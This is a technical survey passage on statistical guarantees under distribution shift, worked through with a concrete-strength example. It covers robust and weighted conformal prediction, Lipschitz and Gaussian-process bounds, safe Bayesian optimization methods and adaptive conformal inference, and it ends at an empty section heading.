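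The bound also applies to a sudden change, such as a new cement. If k calibration points came after the change, the coverage loss is at most 0.99 to the power k, however large the change was. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 specimens and 5 points after 300, so the engineer must crush several hundred specimens of the new concrete before the guarantee is useful again.

Barber and colleagues tested these weights on simulated data and on electricity transfers between two Australian states. They predicted the transfers from prices and demand at 3,444 time points over two and a half years. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate outcome instead of setting calibration data aside. The last method in the table also gives recent data more weight when fitting the model. Each cell shows coverage (the target is 90%) and average interval width.

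| Data | No weights | Weighted residuals | Weighted residuals and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no shift | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |
| Electricity, random order | 89.9%, 0.639 | 90.8%, 0.652 | 90.8%, 0.663 |

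Weighting the residuals recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals by 7% to 15%. Updating the model as well brought coverage to about 90%, with narrower intervals than the unweighted method produced, because it reduced the prediction errors. When there was no shift, weighting did little harm. The coverage on the electricity data is observed rather than guaranteed, because the distances in the bound are unknown for those data. Barber and colleagues say that the bound is uninformative if those distances are large, and that users need some prior knowledge of how their data change.

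### A known change in inputs plus a limited unknown one

An engineer may know the new mix of ages exactly and worry only about a modest change in the cement, but a single radius cannot reflect that knowledge. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, instead let the limits on the density ratio depend on the input, so that ℓ(x) ≤ ratio ≤ u(x) for every outcome at input x. They developed the method for medical and social studies, where an unrecorded factor may influence both who receives a treatment and how well they do.

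The method sorts the calibration residuals and gives the small ones their lowest permitted weights and the large ones their highest. It chooses the smallest k for which

Σ(i ≤ k) ℓᵢ / [Σ(i ≤ k) ℓᵢ + Σ(i > k) uᵢ + u_new] ≥ 1 − α,

and uses the k-th smallest residual as the threshold. If the limits are correct, target coverage is at least 1 − α in finite samples.

In the earlier example, the calibration set had 50 specimens of each age, and the density ratio of the inputs was 0.2 for 7-day and 1.8 for 28-day specimens. Weighted conformal prediction gave a threshold of 10.4 MPa for a new 28-day specimen. If the altered cement may also raise or lower the density of any strength, given the recipe and age, by a factor of up to Γ = 1.5, the limits on each weight are its old value divided by 1.5 and multiplied by 1.5. The threshold then rises to 11.8 MPa, the largest residual in the set. If Γ exceeds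 about 1.7, the interval is infinite.

The simpler argument used for a density ratio of at most 5 lets the engineer tolerate a larger Γ here. The unknown change multiplies the miss rate by at most Γ, so she can run weighted conformal prediction at level 1 − α/Γ, which keeps her interval finite for Γ up to about 2.8. Both approaches need the density ratio of the inputs, and errors in estimating it weaken the guarantee. In simulations with 4 or 20 inputs and Γ between 1 and 5, Jin and colleagues estimated the limits from data and still found coverage at or above every nominal level from 10% to 90%.

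### Several source distributions

A company with several plants has more than one source distribution, and its next plant may resemble a mixture of them. *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) extends the f-divergence method to every target within a radius ρ of some mixture of the sources, even if the mixture's proportions are unknown. The worst-case threshold is the largest of the sources' individual thresholds, all computed at the same raised quantile level.

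If the 95% quantiles of the residuals at three plants are 6, 7 and 9 MPa, a threshold of 9 MPa covers at least 95% of outcomes at each plant and in any mixture of them. To allow for a further shift of 0.03 in total variation distance, the company takes the largest of the three 98% quantiles. Pooling the data would give a smaller threshold that covers too few outcomes at the third plant. A robust method centred on the pool would need a large radius to correct this. With ten equally represented plants, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the case f(t) = t log t) of a single plant from the pool can be as large as log 10, or about 2.3.

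With three plants and no further shift, Zou and Liu's correction for finite samples requires about 1,700 calibration points per plant to give a finite 95% interval. For total variation, a simpler argument reduces this to 19 per plant, or 49 with the additional distance of 0.03. Split conformal prediction at each plant guarantees average coverage there, and using the largest of the plants' thresholds cannot lower it.

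Zou and Liu confirmed their guarantee on simulated data, where ordinary split conformal prediction had coverage below the target level. They did not test it on real data because, they say, they do not know how to set ρ for existing datasets.

### Distances in the units of the outcome

Total variation and the density ratio don't measure how far outcomes move, so a harmless change can register as a severe one. If the noise in concrete strength is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 MPa, a uniform loss of 0.4 MPa brings the total variation distance to 0.05. No finite interval can then be guaranteed to have 95% coverage, although the coverage of an interval centred on the old mean falls by only about 0.2 percentage points. Comparing the distributions of the absolute residuals, which are all that coverage depends on, raises the tolerable loss to about 1.4 MPa. The density ratio is unbounded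 for any loss of strength, however small.

Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Under the strictest version, W∞, no part of it may move further than a set radius. If every residual grows by at most 2 MPa, adding 2 MPa to the threshold preserves coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) keeps this addition separate from the allowance for an unlucky calibration set, so a reviewer can see how much each adds to the width.

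Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of limit. A share ρ of the probability may move anywhere, and the rest may move by at most ε. If ε is measured in the residuals, the robust threshold is

the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the source residuals, plus ε.

With ρ = 0.03, ε = 2 MPa and a 98% quantile of 7 MPa, the threshold is 7 + 2 = 9 MPa. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same rule to planning in changed environments. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation result, so the interval is still infinite when ρ reaches α.

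An engineer may prefer to define ε as the size of a shift in the inputs, such as the possible drift of a sensor. She then needs to know how much the residual can change for a given change in the input. This is difficult for tree models, because their predictions jump when an input crosses a split.

Limits on the average movement give weaker guarantees. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the coverage gap by the peak source score density multiplied by the average distance scores must move. For the Gaussian noise above, the density of the absolute residuals peaks at 0.27 per MPa, so an average movement of 0.2 MPa gives a bound of about 5 percentage points. This bound applies to the gap averaged over all nominal levels from 0% to 100%, so the loss at 95% can be larger. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) derives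 a related bound for coverage at individual inputs, but it uses the distance between the joint distributions, which the engineer cannot calculate without target outcomes.

### Where the radius comes from

All of these guarantees depend on a radius, an upper limit on the distance between the training and target joint distributions of inputs and outcomes, and the engineer has not yet seen the target outcomes. Unlabelled target inputs can show that the radius is too small, because the joint distance is at least as large as the distance between the input distributions. The engineer cannot use them to confirm that the radius is large enough, since the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change while the input distribution stays the same.

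Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating the radius from variation within the calibration data. They draw many random directions in the input space and, along each one, find the slice of data with the worst coverage among those containing at least a chosen share of the points. They raise the threshold until coverage in the worst slice reaches 95% for most directions, then calculate the radius that corresponds to that threshold. A faster version regresses the scores on the inputs and examines only the direction in which the scores grow. On newly collected versions of two image datasets, ordinary conformal prediction had coverage of 88% against a target of 95% on one and 80% against a target of 90% on the other. Using the estimated radii raised coverage on both.

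Cauchois and colleagues call this procedure a heuristic and the right level of robustness the most glaring open question. The procedure assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data. With concrete data that stop at day 28, it could detect that predictions are worse for 28-day specimens than for 7-day ones, but it would produce the same radius whether or not strength collapsed after day 28.

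Past shifts are better evidence if there are enough of them. Suppose a company has measured the distance from its source data to each of m earlier plants, and uses the largest of these distances as the radius. If the next plant is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the rank argument shows that its distance exceeds the radius with probability at most 1/(m + 1). The company therefore needs 19 earlier plants to hold that risk to 5%. If its intervals are designed for 95% coverage within the radius, overall coverage is then at least 90%. Zou and Liu attribute a similar assumption to Fisch and colleagues, that source and target domains are independent draws from one population of domains. Few companies have 19 comparable plants, and each measured distance has estimation error.

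A physical tolerance can be easier to check. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) assume the radius is known in advance and argue that this is natural where physical constraints limit the disturbance to a sensor. If a crushing machine is certified accurate to within 0.5 MPa, the engineer can add 0.5 MPa to her threshold and cite the certificate. This protects her against the machine's errors but not against a change in the cement.

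If the radius is too small, guaranteed coverage declines gradually at first. An engineer who allows for a total variation distance of 0.03 still has at least 88% coverage if the true distance is 0.10. If she allows for a density ratio of 5 and the true ratio is 20, she has at least 80%. She cannot calculate these figures in advance because they depend on the true size of the shift. If the shift is large enough, the guaranteed coverage falls to zero.

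A larger radius guards against undercoverage but makes prediction sets larger, and sometimes even an exact correction produces sets too large to be useful. Siahkali and colleagues added increasing noise and changes of appearance to images of handwritten digits and set nominal coverage at 80%. Coverage with the source threshold fell from 72% to 24% between the mildest and the most severe shift they tabulate. A threshold calibrated on labelled target images kept coverage at 80%, but the average prediction set grew from 0.8 to 5.5 of the ten digits. (An average below one means some sets were empty.) With the same classifier and score, no choice of radius could have made those sets much smaller while keeping 80% coverage.

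Jin and colleagues avoid committing to one radius by reporting, for each prediction, the smallest Γ at which the conclusion no longer holds. In a study of a programme meant to improve students' results, this value was above 2 for 7.2% of the students. If the true Γ is at most 2, the chance that a single student did not benefit and still has a value above 2 is at most 10%. False positives alone could therefore account for the 7.2%, so the result does not show that this share of students benefited.

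An engineer could do the same for a concrete beam that needs a strength of 30 MPa when the model predicts 42 MPa. The decision is safe if the error is at most 12 MPa. If intervals of ±12 MPa cover 99.2% of source outcomes, they keep at least 95% coverage up to a total variation distance of 0.042 or a density ratio of 6.25. She still has to judge whether the new concrete could differ by more than that, but she can ask a materials specialist before the beam is poured.

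## Do smoothness assumptions give bounds that hold away from the data?

A materials specialist may find it easier to judge how concrete behaves than how much next year's specimens will differ in distribution from this year's. The specialist may know, for instance, that after day 28 the average strength of a given mix changes by at most 0.1 MPa a day. This limit restricts the unknown function f, which gives the average outcome at each input, but does not restrict which inputs will occur. A bound derived from it can hold for 90-day concrete even if the laboratory has tested none, because the limit rules out a collapse in strength after day 28.

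Assuming only that f is smooth allows any strength at 90 days, so the assumption must include a numerical limit. This can be a limit on the slope of f or on a norm that combines the size and roughness of f. Both kinds of limit give bounds only on f, so an interval for the next measured strength must also allow for noise.

### Bounds from a slope limit

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this condition to the error of a learned model g. If x′ is an input where the error is known, then

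|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − g(x′)| + L × distance(x, x′),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference f − g. The error at x cannot exceed the error at x′ plus the most that the error can change on the way.

Suppose a tree ensemble predicts 40 MPa for one recipe at every age from day 28 onwards, and the true average strength at day 28 is 41 MPa. Because the prediction is constant, the error changes as fast as the average strength does. If the average strength changes by at most 0.1 MPa a day, the error at 90 days is at most 1 + 0.1 × 62 = 7.2 MPa, and the average strength lies between 32.8 and 47.2 MPa.

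Suppose a slow reaction actually reduces the strength by 0.3 MPa a day. The average at 90 days is then 22.4 MPa, more than 10 MPa below the lower limit. With the correct constant of 0.3, the error bound is 19.6 MPa, and the resulting range of 20.4 to 59.6 MPa contains the true average but is too wide to help much with a design. The engineer cannot determine from measurements up to day 28 which constant to use.

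The constant L must hold over the whole region between the two inputs. Concrete gains strength fastest in its first days, perhaps by 3 MPa a day, and a constant that large would give an error bound of 187 MPa at 90 days, so the engineer needs a separate, smaller constant for later ages. With eight inputs, she must also choose a distance measure that combines days with kilograms of cement, and L depends on that choice.

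*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) bounds a network's largest error over a region using the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for the network and one for the true function. The engineer can build the network so that its constant is guaranteed to stay below a chosen value, but the constant for the true function must come from knowledge of the concrete.

### Estimating the constant from data

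The slope between any two noise-free data points is at most the Lipschitz constant L, so the steepest slope in the data is a lower bound on L. This slope can show that a proposed value of L is too small, but it can't confirm that a value is large enough, because f may be steeper in a narrow gap between data points. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise states that, without samples at every input, data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant but not an upper one.

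The steepest slope among sampled points can fall far below the true Lipschitz constant when there are many inputs. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the worst-case probability that this estimate misses the constant by more than a tolerance τ. With n random points and d inputs, that probability is at most 3 exp(−nκτ^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. Under this bound, halving the tolerance at the same probability takes twice as many points with one input and about 33,000 times as many with eight.

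Noise causes the opposite error, making the estimated slope too steep. If two specimens tested at ages one day apart differ in strength by 4 MPa through noise alone, the slope between them is 4 MPa a day, and it is infinite if they differ in strength at the same age.

Knuth and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how far the true constant lies above the observed slopes:

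1. Draw many random pairs of inputs from the region, compute the slope of the model's error between each pair, and keep the steepest.
2. Repeat this to obtain a sample of steepest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−((γ − s)/a)^b) for slopes s below γ. The parameter γ is the highest possible slope, so it serves as the estimate of L.
4. Test the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, and give no estimate if the test rejects it.
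5. Add a multiple of the standard error to γ, so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability ρ.

Their robot planner needs three such constants, and its guarantee holds with probability ρ³. If ρ is 95%, that is about 86%.

*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) justifies using the reverse Weibull distribution on the grounds that the slopes of a Lipschitz function have an upper limit. If suitably scaled maxima of independent draws converge to a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit. But maxima of a bounded quantity can also converge to the Gumbel family if values close to the quantity's upper limit are rare enough. The goodness-of-fit test is a check against this, but failing to reject a distribution does not prove that it is correct.

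Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that the probability ρ is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs in each maximum. They also require independent samples from the region and a noise-free system. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still proposes the estimate for safety-critical use, and takes the fitted γ as the constant without adding a margin.

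Extrapolation fails the sampling requirement, because slopes from specimens up to 28 days old are not a sample of the slopes after day 28, however well the distribution fits. A constant estimated from the data can support a bound between data points, but a bound beyond them needs a constant from another source.

### The Gaussian-process bound

Bounds from Gaussian processes have the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x),

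where μ(x) is the posterior mean, σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation without observation noise, and β is a multiplier. The bound widens away from the data because σ(x) grows. Whether it holds depends on β, which in turn depends on how large and rough f is.

The kernel k supplies the scale for measuring this. Each kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ) and their limits. The RKHS norm of such a sum is

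‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

Among functions of similar height, those that vary quickly relative to the kernel have larger norms. With a bell-shaped kernel of height 1, a single bump of height 2.7 has a norm of 2.7. Subtracting one bump of height 10 from another, when their centres have a kernel value of 0.9, gives a function that also stays within ±2.7 but swings from one extreme to the other. Its norm is √(100 + 100 − 180), or about 4.5.

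Without noise, the bound holds with β equal to ‖f‖. The value f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel function centred at x. The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of observed values of f, so the error f(x) − μ(x) is the inner product of f with a difference of kernel functions. The norm of that difference is σ(x), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the absolute error is at most ‖f‖σ(x).

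With noise, β needs an extra term. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version that an engineer can compute:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper limit on ‖f‖, R limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the regression, K is the matrix of kernel values between the data points, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. We can compute K from the data and estimate R from repeated tests, but B has to come from prior knowledge.

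For example, suppose the prior for a concrete's average strength has a mean of 40 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa, and tests have established that the average is exactly 40 MPa at day 28. The kernel is 100 exp(−t²/2ℓ²) for ages t days apart, where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 60 days, σ at day 90 is 8.1 MPa, and B = 2 gives a range of 23.8 to 56.2 MPa. With ℓ = 200 days and the same B, the range is 33.9 to 46.1 MPa.

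A fall to 25 MPa at 90 days requires a norm of at least 1.9 with the shorter length scale and at least 5.0 with the longer one. A limit of 2 therefore allows this fall only with the shorter length scale. The engineer can't judge whether B is large enough without also considering the kernel.

Far from all data, μ and σ return to their prior values, and the bound without noise becomes 40 ± 20 MPa. Any function with a norm of at most 2 satisfies this bound, so at such distances it follows from the assumption alone, not from the measurements.

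### Bayesian intervals and worst-case bounds

Engineers more often use the Gaussian process's Bayesian interval, which has the same form, with β = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 95% is a probability over functions drawn at random from the prior. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, stress that this probability is guaranteed only under the Gaussian-process model, which is generally misspecified. The engineering benchmark used Bayesian intervals for its Gaussian processes.

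The worst-case bound treats f as fixed and takes the probability over the noise alone. It holds simultaneously at every input and after every new observation, whereas the Bayesian interval applies to one input at a time. Without noise, the usual multiplier of 2 gives a worst-case bound only for functions with a norm of at most 2, and a function with a norm of 10 may need a multiplier of 10.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy points between 0 and 1, then checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the function everywhere between −2 and 2. On average, the function left the band in 27% of datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The band must therefore have failed in nearly all datasets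 for some functions and in almost none for others, and an engineer working with a single function does not know which kind it is.

### Can an engineer supply the norm?

Much of the debate about B concerns safe Bayesian optimization, in which an algorithm tunes a machine by trial and must avoid settings whose performance f falls below a threshold h. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe and adds others when a Gaussian-process lower bound on f, extended to them using a limit on f's slope, stays above h. If the lower bound is too high, the algorithm may run the machine at an unsafe setting.

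Fiedler and colleagues found that implementations generally replace the theoretical β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee. They restored it by using the formula above, which requires the user to supply B. They reviewed the known expressions for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Expressions that use function values at finitely many inputs give only lower limits, as observed slopes do for L. For many kernels, the norm is also a weighted integral over the frequencies in f, with high frequencies weighted more heavily. That helps intuition, but an engineer can't get the frequency spectrum of concrete's strength curve from knowing that concrete hardens slowly.

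The function must also belong to the kernel's RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the RKHS for one length scale but not for another, and that no finite B is correct when the function is outside the RKHS. In practice, users often fit the length scale to the same data.

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) consider prior knowledge of the norm a reasonable minimal assumption. When the norm is unknown, they suggest deliberately overestimating it, although this slows exploration. Fiedler and colleagues had already objected that users cannot tell what counts as an overestimate, and that a very large norm bound B can stop exploration.

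### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It needs a slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at setting x′, the algorithm treats another setting x as safe if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The bound holds because the true value at x′ is at least y − E, and the true value at x can be lower than that at x′ by at most L times the distance between them. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. The search still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a poor kernel or a wrong β can only make the search less efficient.

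The same rule applies to a beam that needs 30 MPa. Suppose a specimen measures 43 MPa at day 28, noise is at most E = 5 MPa, and strength changes by at most 0.1 MPa a day. The average strength at 90 days is then at least 43 − 5 − 6.2 = 31.8 MPa. An individual beam can be 5 MPa weaker than the average, which lowers the limit to 26.8 MPa, so the engineer cannot approve it. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E for a different reason, to avoid false alarms when measurement error makes a safe setting look unsafe. For concrete, part of the noise is real variation in strength, so safety requires subtracting E a second time. If the noise is Gaussian, it has no upper limit, and a fixed E is only an approximation.

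The comparison used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 runs per function. Performance in this table is how far the final setting's value rose from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that did not start | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
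| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

The permitted probability of a violation was 1%. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate across functions was within that limit, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and the worst one had violations in more than 13% of runs. A test on a few typical functions could easily miss this. Using twice the correct norm kept the runs safe but left most of them unable to start, which weakens the case for deliberately overestimating it.

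The comparison does not show that engineers can choose L correctly. Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope of each test function on a fine grid and added 10%. They could do this only because they knew the functions. They also reject estimating L during the search, because each measurement would already have to be safe.

### Physical knowledge as a source of limits

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later summary for control engineers, suggests deriving the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. Unlike a norm, a slope limit has physical units, so a specialist can discuss whether 0.1 MPa a day is plausible for a given mix and name the reactions that would make it false. A simulation can also supply a slope, but that slope is only as good as the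 simulator's model of untested conditions.

Slope limits are one example of what Fiedler and colleagues (2024) call geometric constraints. They cite earlier work that builds such constraints into kernel-based bounds and leave wider use of these constraints in safe optimization to future research.

Assuming monotonicity, meaning that a function never falls as an input increases, can tighten the bounds. In the earlier example, the average strength was 41 MPa at day 28, and a slope limit of 0.3 MPa a day allowed anything from 22.4 to 59.6 MPa at day 90. If average strength never falls with age, the lower limit rises to 41 MPa and the upper limit stays the same. A designer who needs only the lower limit can then do without the slope limit. But assuming monotonicity means assuming that the slow damaging reaction does not happen.

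### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) argue in *PACSBO* that the slope and noise limits in LoSBO are usually unknown too. Their algorithm keeps the Gaussian-process bound and estimates B as measurements arrive.

The norm of the posterior mean tends to approach the true norm from below, so using it directly would be unsafe. Instead, the algorithm feeds it and a measure of sampling density into a neural network trained on artificial functions to predict the true norm. The algorithm then generates random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. It accepts the network's prediction if this is at least the average of those norms plus a margin to account for the finite number of functions. Otherwise it generates more functions, and if the prediction is still too low when it reaches a preset maximum, it multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

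Tokmak and colleagues prove that a prediction that passes this check is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all the random functions the algorithm could generate. With 5,000 functions and δ = 10%, the margin is under 2% of the range of their norms, so nearly all of the risk is that this assumption is false. The user influences whether it holds by choosing how large the random coefficients can be, and this choice in effect replaces the choice of B.

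Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially with a very large true norm and few samples. It would fail, for example, if the unknown function had a narrow spike between the measurements. For a function with a norm of 1, the accepted estimate had to exceed 5.7 with 5 samples, 3.0 with 20 and 1.7 with 50, so the check became less conservative as the data filled the region. As with slopes, this helps more between data points than beyond them.

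In one simulation the true norm was 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO stayed safe even though its coefficients were also too small. Tokmak and colleagues note that the formal guarantee means little with such small coefficients, so it was the neural network's prediction that kept PACSBO safe. They also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances upright by swinging an arm, and saw no failures in 15 samples. If each sample had an independent 10% chance of failure, all 15 would still be safe about one time in five. The paper leaves a proof of the whole algorithm's safety to future work.

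### What happens when the kernel is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt with errors in both the norm and the kernel. Their safety function had a norm of 1.69 under a kernel with a length scale of 0.9. In the misspecified case, SafeOpt used a length scale of 2.7, which assumes the function varies three times as slowly.

SafeOpt had no unsafe trials in 20 when feedback was noise-free, the kernel was correct and the norm limit B was at or above the true norm, consistent with its theoretical guarantee. When B was too small or the kernel was wrong, more than 10% of trials were unsafe. In a noisy version, Zhang and colleagues set B to ten times the norm under the correct kernel. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt still missed its target of a 90% chance of no unsafe trials, except when the noise was large enough to widen its bounds. Setting a large B therefore does not reliably compensate for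 a poor length scale.

Zhang and colleagues compared SafeOpt with their own SAFE-BOCP, which uses online conformal prediction to adjust β according to the safety of past trials. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe trials within the chosen tolerance under both kernels, and its noise-free guarantee requires no assumption about the safety function. However, it requires feedback after every trial and at least one known safe setting to fall back on. It also cannot guarantee zero violations. A tolerance of 10% allows two unsafe trials in 20, which is acceptable for film recommendations, one of the applications they tested, but not for a machine that a single failure would destroy.

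## Can coverage be corrected or monitored during operation?

SAFE-BOCP adjusts its bounds after each outcome, and the same approach works for prediction intervals. If a concrete plant crushes a specimen from every batch to measure its strength, the engineer can widen the next interval after a miss and narrow it after a hit. She can also use the record of misses to test whether coverage has fallen. Both methods require measured outcomes. She can check whether these arrive, but they may come late or for only some batches.

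### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the method on which most later work builds. At step t, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets the interval from the 1 − αₜ quantile of past residuals. It then updates αₜ when the outcome arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025. So 19 hits cancel one miss, which is the ratio of hits to misses at 95% coverage.

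The guarantee follows from the fact that αₜ cannot wander far. If it falls below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome is a hit and αₜ rises. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and αₜ falls. Since no step is larger than γ, αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ,

and therefore

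|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.955/(0.005T), or 191/T. The maximum deviation is therefore about 19 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and about 2 points after 10,000. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those with extrapolation and conditional shift.

The bound is much tighter for undercoverage alone. Since α_{T+1} is at least −0.005, the equation above limits the number of misses to 5% of the predictions plus 11. After 1,000 predictions the miss rate is at most 6.1%, and after 10,000 it is at most 5.1%. The 19 points come from overcoverage, where αₜ has risen towards 1 because the intervals missed too rarely.

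Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% and the last 1,250 trading days as the calibration set. They show four stocks for which fixed intervals clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over periods of 500 days, ACI's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. This is good evidence against long periods of poor coverage but not against short ones, because ten misses in a row would lower a 500-day average by less than two percentage points.

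### Correct averages with bad intervals

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than those for exchangeable data, because it concerns only the average over the stream of predictions. Suppose the calibration residuals come from a noisy period and the next 1,000 batches are easy to predict, so every strength falls inside its interval. By then αₜ has risen from 0.05 to 0.30, and the intervals use only the 70% quantile of the residuals. If the cement now changes so much that every finite interval misses, 64 intervals in a row miss before αₜ falls below 0. Coverage over all 1,064 predictions is still 94% at that point, even though every interval since the cement changed has missed.

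If the engineer never adds new residuals to the calibration set, the method then settles into a cycle. It returns 19 infinite intervals while αₜ climbs back to 0, then one finite interval that misses the true value. Coverage is exactly 95%, but none of the intervals is useful. The guarantee does not require updating the quantiles, but Gibbs and Candès avoid this cycle by recalculating them from recent data, so the larger residuals eventually widen the finite intervals.

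A larger step size shortens runs of misses but makes infinite intervals more common. With γ = 0.05, two misses in quick succession lower αₜ from 0.05 to below 0, and about 18 infinite intervals follow, even if the misses occurred by chance. An engineer who reports ACI's average coverage should therefore also report the share of infinite intervals and the longest run of misses.

### The cost of a tight average

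A strict limit on the average miss rate makes some intervals wider than necessary even if the distribution does not shift. Suppose every interval has exactly 95% coverage and misses are independent. In 10,000 predictions, the expected number of misses is 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. The number of misses exceeds 500 by more than 11, the maximum excess under ACI, roughly 30% of the time. ACI prevents this by widening the intervals after an unlucky run, although the run does not help predict misses in later batches.

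Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate how much such corrections can worsen the coverage of individual intervals. They require the long-run miss rate to be within κT^(−β) of α for every sequence, so a larger β is a stricter limit. They then add up, over T steps of independent data, the gap between the nominal coverage and each interval's actual coverage given the past. Without a limit, no method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √T, and split conformal prediction recalibrated on all past data achieves that rate. A limit with β up to 1/2 doesn't change the best achievable rate, but with a larger β the total must grow at least as fast as T^β.

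ACI with a constant step has β = 1, so its total grows in proportion to T and its coverage never settles. Gui and colleagues analyse a version that adjusts the threshold directly, with steps that shrink like t^(−(1−β)). Its total grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than necessary for every β between 0 and 1. Their own method returns an infinite interval when a miss would break the limit, an empty one when a hit would, and the ordinary split conformal interval otherwise. In simulations of 250,000 steps, it accumulated smaller gaps than ACI at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At β = 0.3, it almost never had to replace the split conformal interval.

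Those simulations used independent data from a single distribution. After a lasting shift, a calibration set that keeps all past residuals changes slowly, so the method would have to rely on infinite intervals to stay within its limit. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the intervals informative while the distribution drifts.

Some users need a limit on misses that holds at every moment. For example, a plant with money for one repair per 20 batches cannot wait for the average miss rate to recover. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) requires that the number of misses after t predictions never exceed αt, rounded down. At 95% coverage (α = 0.05), this permits no miss in the first 19 predictions, so each of those intervals must span the whole range of possible outcomes, which has to be finite.

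Liu also calculates the smallest possible increase in total interval size for independent data from a known distribution. The increase grows like log T if the engineer judges size only at a date fixed in advance, like T^(1/3) if she wants the expected increase to be small at every date, and like √T if she judges size at the worst date in hindsight. All three become negligible per prediction as T grows, so in stable conditions the hard limit enlarges the intervals mainly at the start. The calculation does not cover interval size after a shift.

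### Faster recovery after a shift

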